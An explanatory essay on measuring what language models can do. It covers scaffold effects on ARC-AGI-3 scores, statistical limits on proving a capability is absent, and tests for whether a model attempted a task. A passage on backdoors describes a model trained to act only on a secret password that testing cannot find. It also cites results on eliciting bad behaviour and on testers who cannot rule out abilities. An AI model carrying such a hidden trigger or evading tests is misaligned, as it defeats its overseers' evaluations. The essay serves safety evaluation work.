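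ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older type of interface that lacked features available through Claude's interface. If it did, the standard scaffold held Sol back more than Opus 5. Such uneven effects are why Harding and Sharadin object to giving every model the same conditions.

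In September ARC Prize ran both kinds of scaffold itself, on OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra and the semi-private games. The "provider adapter" preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
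|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the effort setting moved Astra's score by 45 points with the standard scaffold but only three with the adapter. A tester who had only the standard scaffold would have concluded that Astra needs maximum effort to play these games even moderately well. Scoring 99.9% with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for 62.7% with the standard scaffold. On the games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

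The adapter gives Astra no information about the games. It only lets the model keep its own earlier work, so 99.9% is the score that counts under the existential definition, unless the tester has a reason to exclude the adapter. ARC Prize still reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard scaffold compares all models through one minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter score measures how well a model does with the features its provider built for it, so it is the better guide for someone choosing a model to use in the provider's own product.

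Astra's 99.9% took both a better model and a better scaffold, so The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. With the standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% on the semi-private games, a 55-point difference that the adapter cannot explain. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3% on the public games.

By November, which model came first also depended on the scaffold. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard and adapter scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the scaffold, but it is presumably an adapter score because it is well above Fable's standard one.

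| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads Astra by 11 points on the standard scaffold and trails it by about two with the adapters. Gemini is 31 points behind the leader on the standard scaffold and almost level with the others with the adapters. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they can hardly separate the models, so a buyer can still use the standard scaffold to see how much worse each model does when it loses its own reasoning.

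ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, including 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. ARC Prize measured the July score with the standard scaffold and the September score with the adapter, so readers can easily mistake the 92-point difference for a gain made under one setup in eight weeks.

### Scaffolds that strong models write for weak ones

Some scaffolds solve part of the task themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. The tasks came from four benchmarks for theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. For example, if Anna leaves the room before Ben moves her keys, a model should say that Anna will look for them in the old place.

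Each strong model, or builder, worked in a coding environment such as Claude Code or Cursor. It received the rules of the task, an example of how to call GPT-5.4-mini, and 195 questions with their answers. It wrote a scaffold, ran it on the 195 questions, studied the mistakes and revised, repeating this about five times on average before submitting. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full test of 3,900 questions, which the builder had not seen.

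The builders could put anything in a scaffold, including prompt templates, solved examples, checks on the answers, and ordinary code that works out an answer without a language model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best builder on average. The table compares its scaffolds, averaged over six runs, with a plain prompt and with UserHarness, a scaffold that people designed for this kind of task:

| Benchmark | What it asks about | Plain prompt | GPT-5.5's scaffolds | UserHarness |
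|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | Whether someone saw a change | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about other people's beliefs, up to four levels deep | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| MMToM-QA | Goals and beliefs behind household actions | 41% | 84% | 98% |
| MuMA-ToM | Several people's goals and beliefs | 47% | 86% | 96% |
| Average | | 48.8% | 87.5% | 93.9% |

BigToM and MMToM-QA both use questions with two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini scored no better than chance on BigToM and below chance on MMToM-QA, so something must have been pushing it towards wrong answers on MMToM-QA. The wording of the questions is a likely cause. Some ask which option is most likely and others which is least likely, and scaffolds with code to handle the reversal scored an average of 9 points higher than scaffolds without it.

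All 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini beat the plain prompt, and they averaged 76.3%. The abstract reports an improvement from 49% to 91%, but 91% is the best of the 57 runs. The average is closer to what someone would get by having one scaffold built, since results varied even for the same builder. Repeat runs in the same setting differed by up to 20 points, often because one coding mistake spoiled the answers to a whole benchmark.

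A scaffold could make up for a smaller model. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% with the plain prompt, well below GPT-5.4-mini's average with a scaffold. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash scored 76.1% with the plain prompt, 27 points ahead of GPT-5.4-mini, but with UserHarness Gemini scored 94.1% and GPT-5.4-mini 93.9%.

All 57 scaffolds made sure they could read the model's answer, and 56 set the temperature to 0. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, a major discovery in 2022, made little difference here. The 45 scaffolds that required it averaged 76.5%, compared with 75.8% for the other 12. The comparison is rough because scaffolds that didn't require step-by-step reasoning often differed in other ways too.

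Scaffolds tended to score higher when they answered more questions by code or fixed rules alone, without the model. Qian and colleagues recorded the share of questions answered this way for some of the runs, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.72. The share averaged 94% on BigToM. One scaffold written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered all 3,900 questions this way and scored 87.9%, which is evidence about Opus's programming and not about GPT-5.4-mini.

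GPT-5.4-mini also wrote its own scaffolds. With the same 195 questions, these averaged 70.6% in Cursor and 65.6% in OpenAI's Codex, about 20 points above the model's plain-prompt score. In this case no stronger model supplied the ideas, although the labelled questions gave some information about the task.

Scaffolds can also lower a model's score. Five of the builders also wrote scaffolds for Gemini-3.5-flash, which raised its average from 76.1% to 87.1%. Almost all of the gain came from BigToM, where Gemini too had scored no better than chance. Its score fell from 82% to 77% on Hi-ToM and from 98% to 96% on MuMA-ToM. Testing a model only inside an elaborate scaffold may therefore understate its capabilities, so the plain prompt is worth trying too.

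### Better setups than the best one tried

These gaps measure how far a poor setup fell below a better one, but they give no upper limit on what a still better setup could reach. Sol scored 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in OpenAI's rerun. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got 95.35% from the same model on the same games.

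Their scaffold, Schema, has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. They ran Sol once at extra-high effort, then reran at maximum effort the games on which it scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each. Keeping the better of two attempts can raise the result slightly by luck. Anyone can study the public games, so a designer can also fit a scaffold to them. Neither effect could plausibly account for most of the 57-point gain.

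When scores stop improving, the model may have reached its ceiling, or the tester may have run out of ideas. The builders in the theory-of-mind study improved their scaffolds by 22 points on average between their first and best attempts on the 195 practice questions. But the number of attempts had almost no relation to the final score (a correlation of 0.17), and who built the scaffold mattered far more.

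Scaffolds from different builders also solved different questions. The strongest each corrected about 83% of the questions GPT-5.4-mini got wrong with the plain prompt, and together they corrected 97%. Some of the 97% is luck, as when a tester picks a separate prompt for each question.

With three scaffolds written by xAI's Grok-0.1, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 56.3%, 7.5 points above its score with the plain prompt. With scaffolds written by GPT-5.5, which had the same 195 questions and the same freedom in what to write, it averaged 31 points more than with Grok-0.1's. A tester who had only Grok-0.1 to write scaffolds could have reported in good faith that they help GPT-5.4-mini only a little.

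## Why the set of capabilities is hard to list or bound

Under the existential definition, a model's capability set contains every task for which some admitted background conditions work. To list the whole set, a tester would have to know all the tasks and try all the conditions. Better scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's score while its weights stayed the same, so any list of its capabilities written before those scaffolds existed would have been incomplete. To bound the set, a tester needs to identify only some tasks outside it, but has to show that no admitted conditions work for any of them.

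### Counting prompts

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) treats every sequence of tokens that fits in the context window as a possible prompt. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵ prompts of one token, 10¹⁰ of two tokens, and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of 1,000 tokens, about a page or two of English. A computer that had tried a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁷.

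Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if there were only ten sensible choices for each token, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts of that length. This count covers only the text. A tester can also change the temperature, the tools and the scaffold, and a scaffold can be any program.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, in the standard type of language model, two different prompts almost never lead to the same internal state at the last token. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from that state. The team also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that led to the same state. The guarantee can fail if developers round a model's numbers, as they often do to save memory. Different states can also produce the same answer, so 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts don't imply 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ kinds of behaviour. Still, a tester normally can't skip a prompt by assuming that it leads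 to the same state as one already tried.

A system with a huge number of possible inputs can sometimes still be described completely. One rule covers all 10²⁰ sums that a ten-digit calculator can do. But nobody has such a rule for a language model, so a model's behaviour with one prompt is often weak evidence about its behaviour with another.

### No catalogue of tasks

The tasks are as hard to list as the prompts. Because of in-context learning, a prompt can define a task that nobody has set before. For example, it might state that a ★ b means 2a + b, and then ask for 7 ★ 4. A prompt could also contain a table that matches each letter of the alphabet to a unique code letter, followed by a message to decode. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ such tables, and each one defines a different decoding task.

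One could count these tasks as a single capability, the ability to apply a table, or as 4 × 10²⁶ separate ones. Reynolds and McDonell's view that examples mostly locate a task the model already knows supports counting them as one. The existential definition doesn't support either count, because it covers only whether the model can do a task that has already been specified.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, define a task as a way of drawing test items plus a rule for judging the answers. Any such combination counts, so the number of tasks is unlimited. For example, any selection from the 10,000 two-digit sums could be a task, such as the sums that need no carrying or the sums of two even numbers. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ selections, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, and nearly all of them are arbitrary. A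 model that gets every sum right can do all of these tasks, so how many capabilities it has depends on how people group the sums. Wu and colleagues therefore define a capability only relative to a chosen task family, and they assume that the tester knows exactly what the family contains.

In practice, companies start from a short list of capabilities to test for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, describes its members' assessments as checks for capabilities specified in advance. This is a reasonable use of a limited budget, but it can't reveal a capability that isn't on the list.

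*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a more open-ended search. One model, the scientist, designs families of tasks for a second model to attempt, then reports on the second model's strengths and limitations based on groups of tasks with surprising results. This can find abilities that people hadn't thought to look for, but it still only samples the possible tasks, so the report can cover only those the scientist model designed and could score.

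If the weights and the admitted conditions stay fixed, a better prompting method expands the known part of a model's capability set but not the set itself. Chain-of-thought prompting added to the known abilities of models that were already in use in 2022, and it removed none. Testers may have to remove an entry because of a mistake, such as a test whose answers had leaked into the prompt, but never because one more prompt failed. Every published list of a model's capabilities may therefore be incomplete.

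Any claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous therefore needs a large margin of safety. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper about how developers can justify such claims, also argues this. GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, has such a margin. For a model closer to being dangerous, developers have to predict how much methods that don't exist yet will add to its capabilities before they can decide how large a margin is enough.

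### Success and failure

The difference between showing that a model can do a task and showing that it can't is a matter of logic. The existential definition asks for one set of conditions in K, the admitted collection, that reaches the threshold θ. To deny that a model has a capability is therefore to make a claim about all of K:

```
M cannot do T   ⇔   for every c in K,  S(M, c, T) < θ
```

One set of conditions that reaches the threshold proves that the model can do the task, but a failure proves only that those particular conditions don't work. Even after a million failures, the rest of K is untested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds among the basic limits of testing, and advises against relying on evaluations as the main way to keep AI safe.

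Sometimes people can show that a model lacks a capability without testing it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example that GPT-2 can't process audio, which follows from its architecture and training data. Such arguments rarely apply to the tasks people worry about, because a model could do those by reading and writing text, and theorists have shown that idealised transformers can carry out any computation. Some testers instead fine-tune a model on the task and use its new score as a practical upper estimate of what prompts can elicit. For most tasks, though, the evidence that a model lacks a capability is that attempts to elicit it have failed.

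### Zero successes in 300 trials

Repeated failures do put an upper limit on a model's plausible success rate. Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random from some collection, runs each one once, and the model fails every time. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher success rate would make that chance even smaller. The tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. The 95% describes the reliability of the method, which would wrongly reach this conclusion for at most about one in twenty models that succeed 1% of the time or more.

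*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses an old statistical rule to work out what tests for harmful behaviour can establish. If a behaviour never appears in testing, the upper confidence limit on its rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. So 3,000 trials without the behaviour put the limit at about 0.1%, and it takes 3 million to lower it to about one in a million.

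Kaur stresses that the rate depends on how the tester chose the prompts and scored the answers, as well as on the model. Suppose that one in every 1,000 prompts in the collection always works and the rest never do. The model then has the capability under the existential definition, but a tester who draws 300 prompts has a 74% chance of seeing only failures. If all the prompts that work are in a style missing from the collection, the success rate is zero and the tester will never find the capability, however many trials they run, though an attacker who writes in that style may find it quickly.

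The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred rewordings of the same request may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials would.

Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result should change a tester's mind, by comparing two possible rates of harmful answers, one half the other. The example is a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests:

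| Rates compared | No harmful answers in 520 | Exactly one harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Favours the lower rate by a factor of 14 | Favours the lower rate by a factor of 7 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.3 | Favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5 |

A single harmful answer favours the lower rate in the top row because a model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers in 520. A clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer when the harm is common, but it provides almost no evidence when the harm is rare. If a laboratory can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate for harms that occur less often than about once in 72,000 prompts.

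These calculations compare one rate with another. To find out whether a model can produce a harmful answer at all, Kaur instead compares two hypotheses, that it can and that it can't. The more reliable the test procedure, the more strongly a reproducible harmful answer supports the first hypothesis. If the procedure has a 1% chance of a false alarm, such an answer favours that hypothesis by a factor of 100. When the behaviour is rare, finding no harmful answer is only weak evidence that the model can't produce one, because testers would usually find none even if it could.

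When skilled people search for a harmful behaviour and don't find it, their failure can be much stronger evidence that a model is acceptable than a list of prompts that doesn't produce the behaviour. In Kaur's example, a search finds harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the search finds nothing, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of 9. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, it would take about 4,400 prompts without the behaviour to provide the same evidence. If the search succeeded on 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would be no evidence.

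Before drawing conclusions from a failed search for any capability, a tester needs to know how often that search succeeds on models that have the capability. They can estimate this from models in which others have already found the capability, but it may have been easiest to find in those models.

### Statistical tests for absent capabilities

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (prepared for ICML 2026) turns these ideas into a formal test. It starts from a safety threshold p₀, the highest success rate that a policy allows. A tester runs n independent trials and counts k successes. If so few successes would be surprising at a true rate of p₀ or more, the tester can conclude that the rate is below the threshold.

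Showing with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a success, or 473 trials if the model succeeds once. Fifty trials without a success can only rule out rates above about 6%, so they give little support to a company's claim that a model "cannot" do something when the threshold is 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results rested on too few trials for the policy claims attached to them.

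A test should also have a good chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. Statisticians call this chance the test's power. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a model's true rate is 0.5%. The model will produce no successes in 299 trials only 22% of the time, so a rule that allows no successes would usually fail to clear it. A larger test that allows a few successes would clear it more often. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a version in which the tester checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough either way. When the capability is absent, this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

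They add corrections for testing several capabilities at once. If a tester runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one mistake can be as high as 40%. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the ten tests, so at a threshold of 1%, each test needs 528 clean trials instead of 299.

The tester's claim is therefore about a rate, and its threshold p₀ has to be above zero because no finite number of failures can rule out a tiny rate of success. The trials also have to represent the prompts that the policy is meant to cover. A tester might sample real conversations for a policy about ordinary users, but attackers change their prompts when one fails, so there is no obvious collection to sample from for a policy about them.

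### Errors that a million tests miss

Similarly, Wu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, even a very large number of tests can't establish that a model never makes a mistake.

Their theorem is about inputs of n bits, of which there are 2ⁿ. A model is either right or wrong on each input, and a tester wants to estimate how many it gets wrong, with an error of at most M. The tester sees only whether each answer is right, but can choose each question in light of the previous results. The pattern of mistakes can be anything that a logic circuit with at most s gates can compute, where s is at least some fixed multiple of n. Wu and colleagues show that no method with T questions can give a good estimate two times out of three for every such pattern if

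```
T × (2M + 1)  ≤  2ⁿ / 4
```

The proof uses two imaginary models, one that makes no mistakes and one that is wrong on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place. A coin toss determines which one the tester gets. With 30-bit inputs there are about 1.07 billion possible questions, and if M is 100, the flawed model gets 201 of them wrong. A tester who asks 1.3 million questions has at most a 25% chance of asking one of those 201, so at least 75% of the time both models answer every question correctly.

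The tester then has to name a number. An estimate of 100 or less is too low by more than 100 if the model is flawed, and an estimate above 100 is too high by more than 100 if the model is perfect. The two models are equally likely, so the tester is wrong at least half the time in these cases and at least 3/8 of the time overall, which is more than the 1/3 that the theorem allows. Choosing the questions at random or adjusting them along the way doesn't help.

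The flawed model can be a small circuit, because to go wrong on a range of inputs it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. A tester may ask many more questions than the number of bits needed to describe the whole circuit and still not find the mistakes. Someone who could read the circuit would find the two numbers in it, but the theorem is about testers who see only the answers.

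It also requires an estimate that holds for every model in the class, including one whose mistakes are in the worst possible place. A few questions may be enough if the tester knows how the model's answers on different inputs are related. Wu and colleagues give the example of models that compute parity, the task on which Gwern saw GPT-3 learn nothing. Suppose a tester knows that the model computes the parity of some of the input's bits, but not which ones. A model that uses the wrong bits gives the wrong answer on exactly half the inputs, so 20 random questions will fail to expose it only about one time in a million.

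Wu and colleagues proved the result for logic circuits. They expect something similar to hold for neural networks, including the transformers behind language models, but haven't proved it. The result also applies only to claims about every input or about a small number of errors, since the same paper shows that random samples can establish average performance.

There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, so a model could be asked to add 8.1 billion ordered pairs of them. If a model adds all of these correctly except for 1,000 scattered pairs, a tester who tries a million pairs at random has an 88% chance of seeing no errors. A million correct answers would show, with 95% confidence, that the model is wrong on fewer than about 3 pairs in a million, but that still allows for some 24,000 wrong pairs. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 1,000 errors, the tester would need about 24 million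 tests.

For most purposes this model can add. Its accuracy is far above any threshold an accountant would set, and a million tests are more than enough to establish that. The undetected errors matter only to someone who wants a guarantee that there are none. A real model's mistakes may also follow a pattern, such as occurring mainly on sums with a carry in every column, and a tester who suspects this can check those sums first. The theorem describes the case in which the tester has no idea where to look.

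### From all instances to all prompts

"The model adds every pair correctly" and "no prompt gets the model to do this" are both claims about every member of a huge collection. One wrong sum would disprove the first and one working prompt would disprove the second, but testing only a sample cannot prove either.

A language model can have a problem similar to Wu and colleagues' flawed circuit. A developer could train the model to do something only when the prompt begins with a secret password of 20 random tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible passwords, so a tester who doesn't know the password has no realistic chance of finding it by trying prompts. Researchers call this a backdoor, and Wu and colleagues describe their theorem as similar in spirit to recent work on the limits of detecting backdoors.

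The analogy is limited because a computer doing 1,000 sums a second could check all 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers in about 94 days, whereas nobody could ever check 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

However, searching for a good prompt often gives partial feedback that searching for wrong sums doesn't. If a new wording raises a model's score from 10% to 20%, the tester knows which way to go next, while 1,000 scattered errors give no warning until the tester hits one. Ordinary abilities also don't seem to depend on one exact prompt. Gwern eventually found a working prompt for most of GPT-3's failures, which would have been impossible if each ability had responded to only one string. A long and skilful search that fails is therefore better evidence that a model lacks an ability than the theorem would suggest, although nobody has shown how much better.

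The consequences also differ. A wrong sum affects one answer among billions, but someone who finds a prompt that gets a model to write malware can reuse it and publish it.

Under the existential definition, a capability can be hard both to confirm and to rule out, because the definition asks for a prompt that works across the task's queries. Suppose the success threshold for five-digit addition is 100%. To confirm that the model has the capability, a tester would need to check some prompt on all 8.1 billion pairs. To confirm that it lacks the capability, they would need to find an error with every possible prompt. Lowering the threshold to 95% makes it easy to confirm that the model has the capability. If the tester picks a prompt and then gets right answers on 59 random pairs in a row, they can be 95% confident that the prompt reaches the threshold. Confirming that the model lacks the capability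 is as hard as before.

Two further results make it even harder to show that a model lacks a capability. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that testers who observe only a model's behaviour can't show that it lacks an ability unless they assume that the model is cooperating. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider a model that is a mixture of a well-behaved part and a sufficiently distinct badly behaved part. They prove that if such a model has any chance of behaving badly in a particular way, some prompts will bring that behaviour out, and longer prompts can do so more reliably.

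### Language as a limited channel

Capabilities are hard to rule out because there might always be an untried prompt that works. But Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* that prompting can't be enough for some tasks. The user knows which task they want done, but the model has only the prompt to go on. If the prompt can't carry enough information to distinguish that task from others, the model has to guess, however capable it is.

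In their example, a patient describes pain to a medical chatbot. The true severity can be any number from 0 to 1, and the right treatment depends on the exact value, but the patient reports it on a scale from 1 to 10. Patients with severities of 0.31 and 0.39 both report a 4. The chatbot's best guess for both is 0.35, the middle of the range, and its guesses will be off by 0.025 on average. More training data or a larger model can't reduce this error, because the exact severity never reaches the chatbot.

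Mguni and colleagues extend this to any system that works from prompts. They imagine it in two parts, one that interprets the prompt and one that solves the task, although a real model needn't contain two such parts. Suppose that there are K equally likely tasks, and that no single interpretation of a prompt serves two of them well. If the system ends up with the wrong task, it pays a penalty of at least δ. Let B be the amount of information about the task, in bits, that survives both the user's wording and the system's interpretation. The average loss on these tasks is then at least

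```
δ × [ 1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K ]
```

whenever the expression in brackets is positive. With 1,024 tasks, log₂ K is 10, because it takes ten bits to pick out one of them. If only four bits get through, the system chooses the wrong task at least half the time, and its average loss is at least half of δ. If nine or more get through, the formula no longer sets a minimum.

Mguni and colleagues argue that longer prompts need not solve the problem, because the formula depends on B and not on the length of the prompt. A patient can write five pages about their pain without describing it any more precisely, and a system that summarises or filters long prompts may discard the detail that mattered. They suggest conveying more information in other ways, such as images, external memory and follow-up questions.

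They also find that error is unavoidable when a system's safety rules exclude the answer the user needs. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of needing urgent care, but the rules never allow the chatbot to give a figure above 60%. Then no wording will produce the right figure, even if the chatbot has understood the case perfectly.

How much the argument limits real systems depends on B, which the theorem doesn't specify. If vocabulary and length were the only limits, a prompt of 1,000 tokens could carry about 16,600 bits, far more than needed to pick out one of 1,024 tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues' earlier result also suggests that the model itself loses little information, since different prompts almost always lead to different internal states. But the differences between those states may be too small to affect the answer, and the result doesn't cover a program that shortens the prompt before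 the model receives it. Information is more likely to be lost because, as in the pain example, the prompt doesn't fully express what the user wants.

Mguni and colleagues' theorem does little to bound a capability set under the existential definition. The theorem concerns the average result when users have to communicate their tasks through a limited interface, while the existential definition applies to each task separately and counts any prompt that works, no matter who could have written it. The patient can't put an exact number on their pain, but if the prompt included "severity 0.31", the chatbot could choose the right treatment. A working prompt therefore exists, even though no patient would know to write it.

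Counting prompts does give a bound, though. There are 2 to the power of 8.1 billion rules that answer yes or no for each of the 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and that number has about 2.4 billion digits. A model at temperature 0 whose output is fully repeatable can follow at most one rule for each possible set of 1,000-token instructions, which makes at most 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rules. So for nearly all the rules, no 1,000-token instructions can make the model follow them, even if it is allowed to get 5% of the pairs wrong. Instructions would have to be about 490 million tokens long to be able to specify every rule.

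This count proves, without any tests, that a model lacks some capabilities, because it covers every prompt of that length. But almost all the rules it excludes are random tables of yes-or-no answers that nobody would want a model to follow. The rules people care about usually have short descriptions, and the count can't show whether a model can follow any particular one.

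## When the prompt supplies the answer

If a prompt is long enough to contain a table of answers, even a random one, a model can answer by finding the right entry and copying it. Under the existential definition, this counts as a capability. Unless testers limit the prompts, the definition therefore makes it too easy to show that a model has an ability.

### Copying

If a prompting strategy includes the correct sum in each prompt, as in "The answer is 57. What is 23 + 34?", any model that can copy can pass a test of addition. Similarly, a tester can get a model to write out a proof of Fermat's last theorem by pasting the proof into the prompt and asking for it back.

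A prompt can supply the answers even if its text is the same for every question. A list of all 10,000 two-digit sums takes up less than 100,000 tokens, and some models accept a million. A tester could put the whole list at the top of every prompt, and any model that can find a line and copy it would count as able to add two-digit numbers.

A prompt that contains the whole answer isn't useful, since the person writing it already has the answer. But many useful prompts supply part of an answer, such as a hint, a worked method or a reference book. The existential definition treats all of these as conditions under which the model runs, not as help with the answer.

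In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. In another version, the user tells the model to answer any question with a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to answer 57. Both answers are correct, but neither is evidence that the model can add, since it could have copied the first from the prompt and reached the second by chance.

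### Lucky prompts

A long search over prompts can also find one that works by luck. For example, a model that answers true-or-false questions at random could get all ten right on a ten-question test with one of 1,000 prompts. The same can happen when the threshold for success is lower. If a test has 20 questions with four options each and the threshold is 60%, a model must get at least 12 right. A model guessing at random has a little under a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so with any one prompt. If a tester tries 1,000 independent prompts, there is about a 60% chance that at least one reaches the threshold, and the model would then count as able to do the task.

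Luck matters less on longer tests. On 100 questions, the best of 1,000 guessing prompts would typically score about 40%, and the chance that any of them reaches 60% is less than one in 500 million. Real prompts are also less varied than independent guesses, because a model gives many of the same answers when a tester only rewords the question. Readers can't judge how much luck contributed to a best score unless the tester reports how many prompts they tried.

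Luck in sampling causes a similar problem. UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary program that picks every token at random, would answer "57" and stop about once in 10 billion runs if its vocabulary had 100,000 tokens. But a tester can also choose the seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, and by trying enough seeds could find one that makes UNIFORM answer "57" every time. That seed would give the same answer to every other question, so the definition has to require success across the task's queries.

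To deal with lucky samples, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of solving it within a computing budget reaches a set level. This rule excludes UNIFORM but not a lucky prompt, because at temperature 0 the same prompt produces nearly the same lucky answers each time.

### Counting only attempts

A model can also get right answers reliably by doing something other than the task. Harding and Sharadin imagine that Kevin, their vase expert, sorts vases by wear, and that the forgeries in his test happen to be the worn ones. They cite a real case from McCoy and colleagues (2019), who studied how well BERT, an early Google language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's high scores came largely from shortcuts, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words. Its score fell on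 examples written so that the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition to the orthodox analysis. They borrow it from a philosophical tradition going back to G. E. Moore, in which a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. On their conditional analysis, a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, its attempts at the task reliably succeed across the task's queries. Harding and Sharadin also call these attempts "trying", but they don't assume that models have intentions. An output counts as an attempt at a task if that is the best explanation of the output. For example, it counts as an attempt at addition if addition explains it better than any rival does, such as repeating a number from the prompt.

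A good explanation also predicts what would happen if the prompt were different, so Harding and Sharadin suggest a test with two parts. The output should change when the tester changes the question, and it should stay the same when the tester changes only the wording. These are the results they would expect for the addition prompts:

| Prompt | Answer | After changing 23 to 24 | After changing "+" to "plus" |
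|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| The same, after an instruction to output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| The same, after an instruction to output a random number from 50 to 60 | 57 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 |

A model told to output 57 gives that answer whatever the sum is, and a model told to pick a random number gives varying answers to the same sum. A random number would match the original answer one time in 11, so the tester needs several rewordings. The chance of five matches in a row is about one in 160,000.

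The tester can also directly check the rival explanation that the model is repeating the number in the instruction. If it is, changing 57 to 62 should make it output 62, and changing "output" to "say" should not change its answer.

The test doesn't require a correct answer. A model whose sums are always one too high is responding to the numbers rather than the wording, so it is trying to add and failing.

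The test depends on where the tester makes the change. Take the prompt "The answer is 57. What is 23 + 34?" If the tester changes 23 to 24 in the finished prompt, a model that copies the supplied answer still says 57 and fails. If the tester changes the query and lets the prompting strategy write a new prompt, the strategy supplies 58, and the copying model seems to respond to the sum. Harding and Sharadin describe changing the input, the version that exposes copying.

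### From the test to a verdict

Harding and Sharadin turn this into an evaluation protocol. The tester chooses many queries and a way of scoring them, and runs every query under each of several sets of background conditions. The tester then discards the outputs that fail a test of whether the model attempted the task. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, it can do the task.

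Suppose a tester runs 200 sums with one prompt. The model attempts 140 of them, gets 133 right, and refuses or produces irrelevant text for the other 60. It answers 66.5% of all the sums correctly, but 95% of those it attempts. With a success threshold of 95%, this prompt is enough to establish the capability under the conditional analysis, while the orthodox analysis requires a better one.

The tester has to decide in advance how to test for attempts. Otherwise they could dismiss wrong answers as non-attempts until only right ones remained. The test also adds runs, because each of the 200 queries has to be run along with three changed sums and three rewordings, for a total of 1,400 runs per set of conditions.

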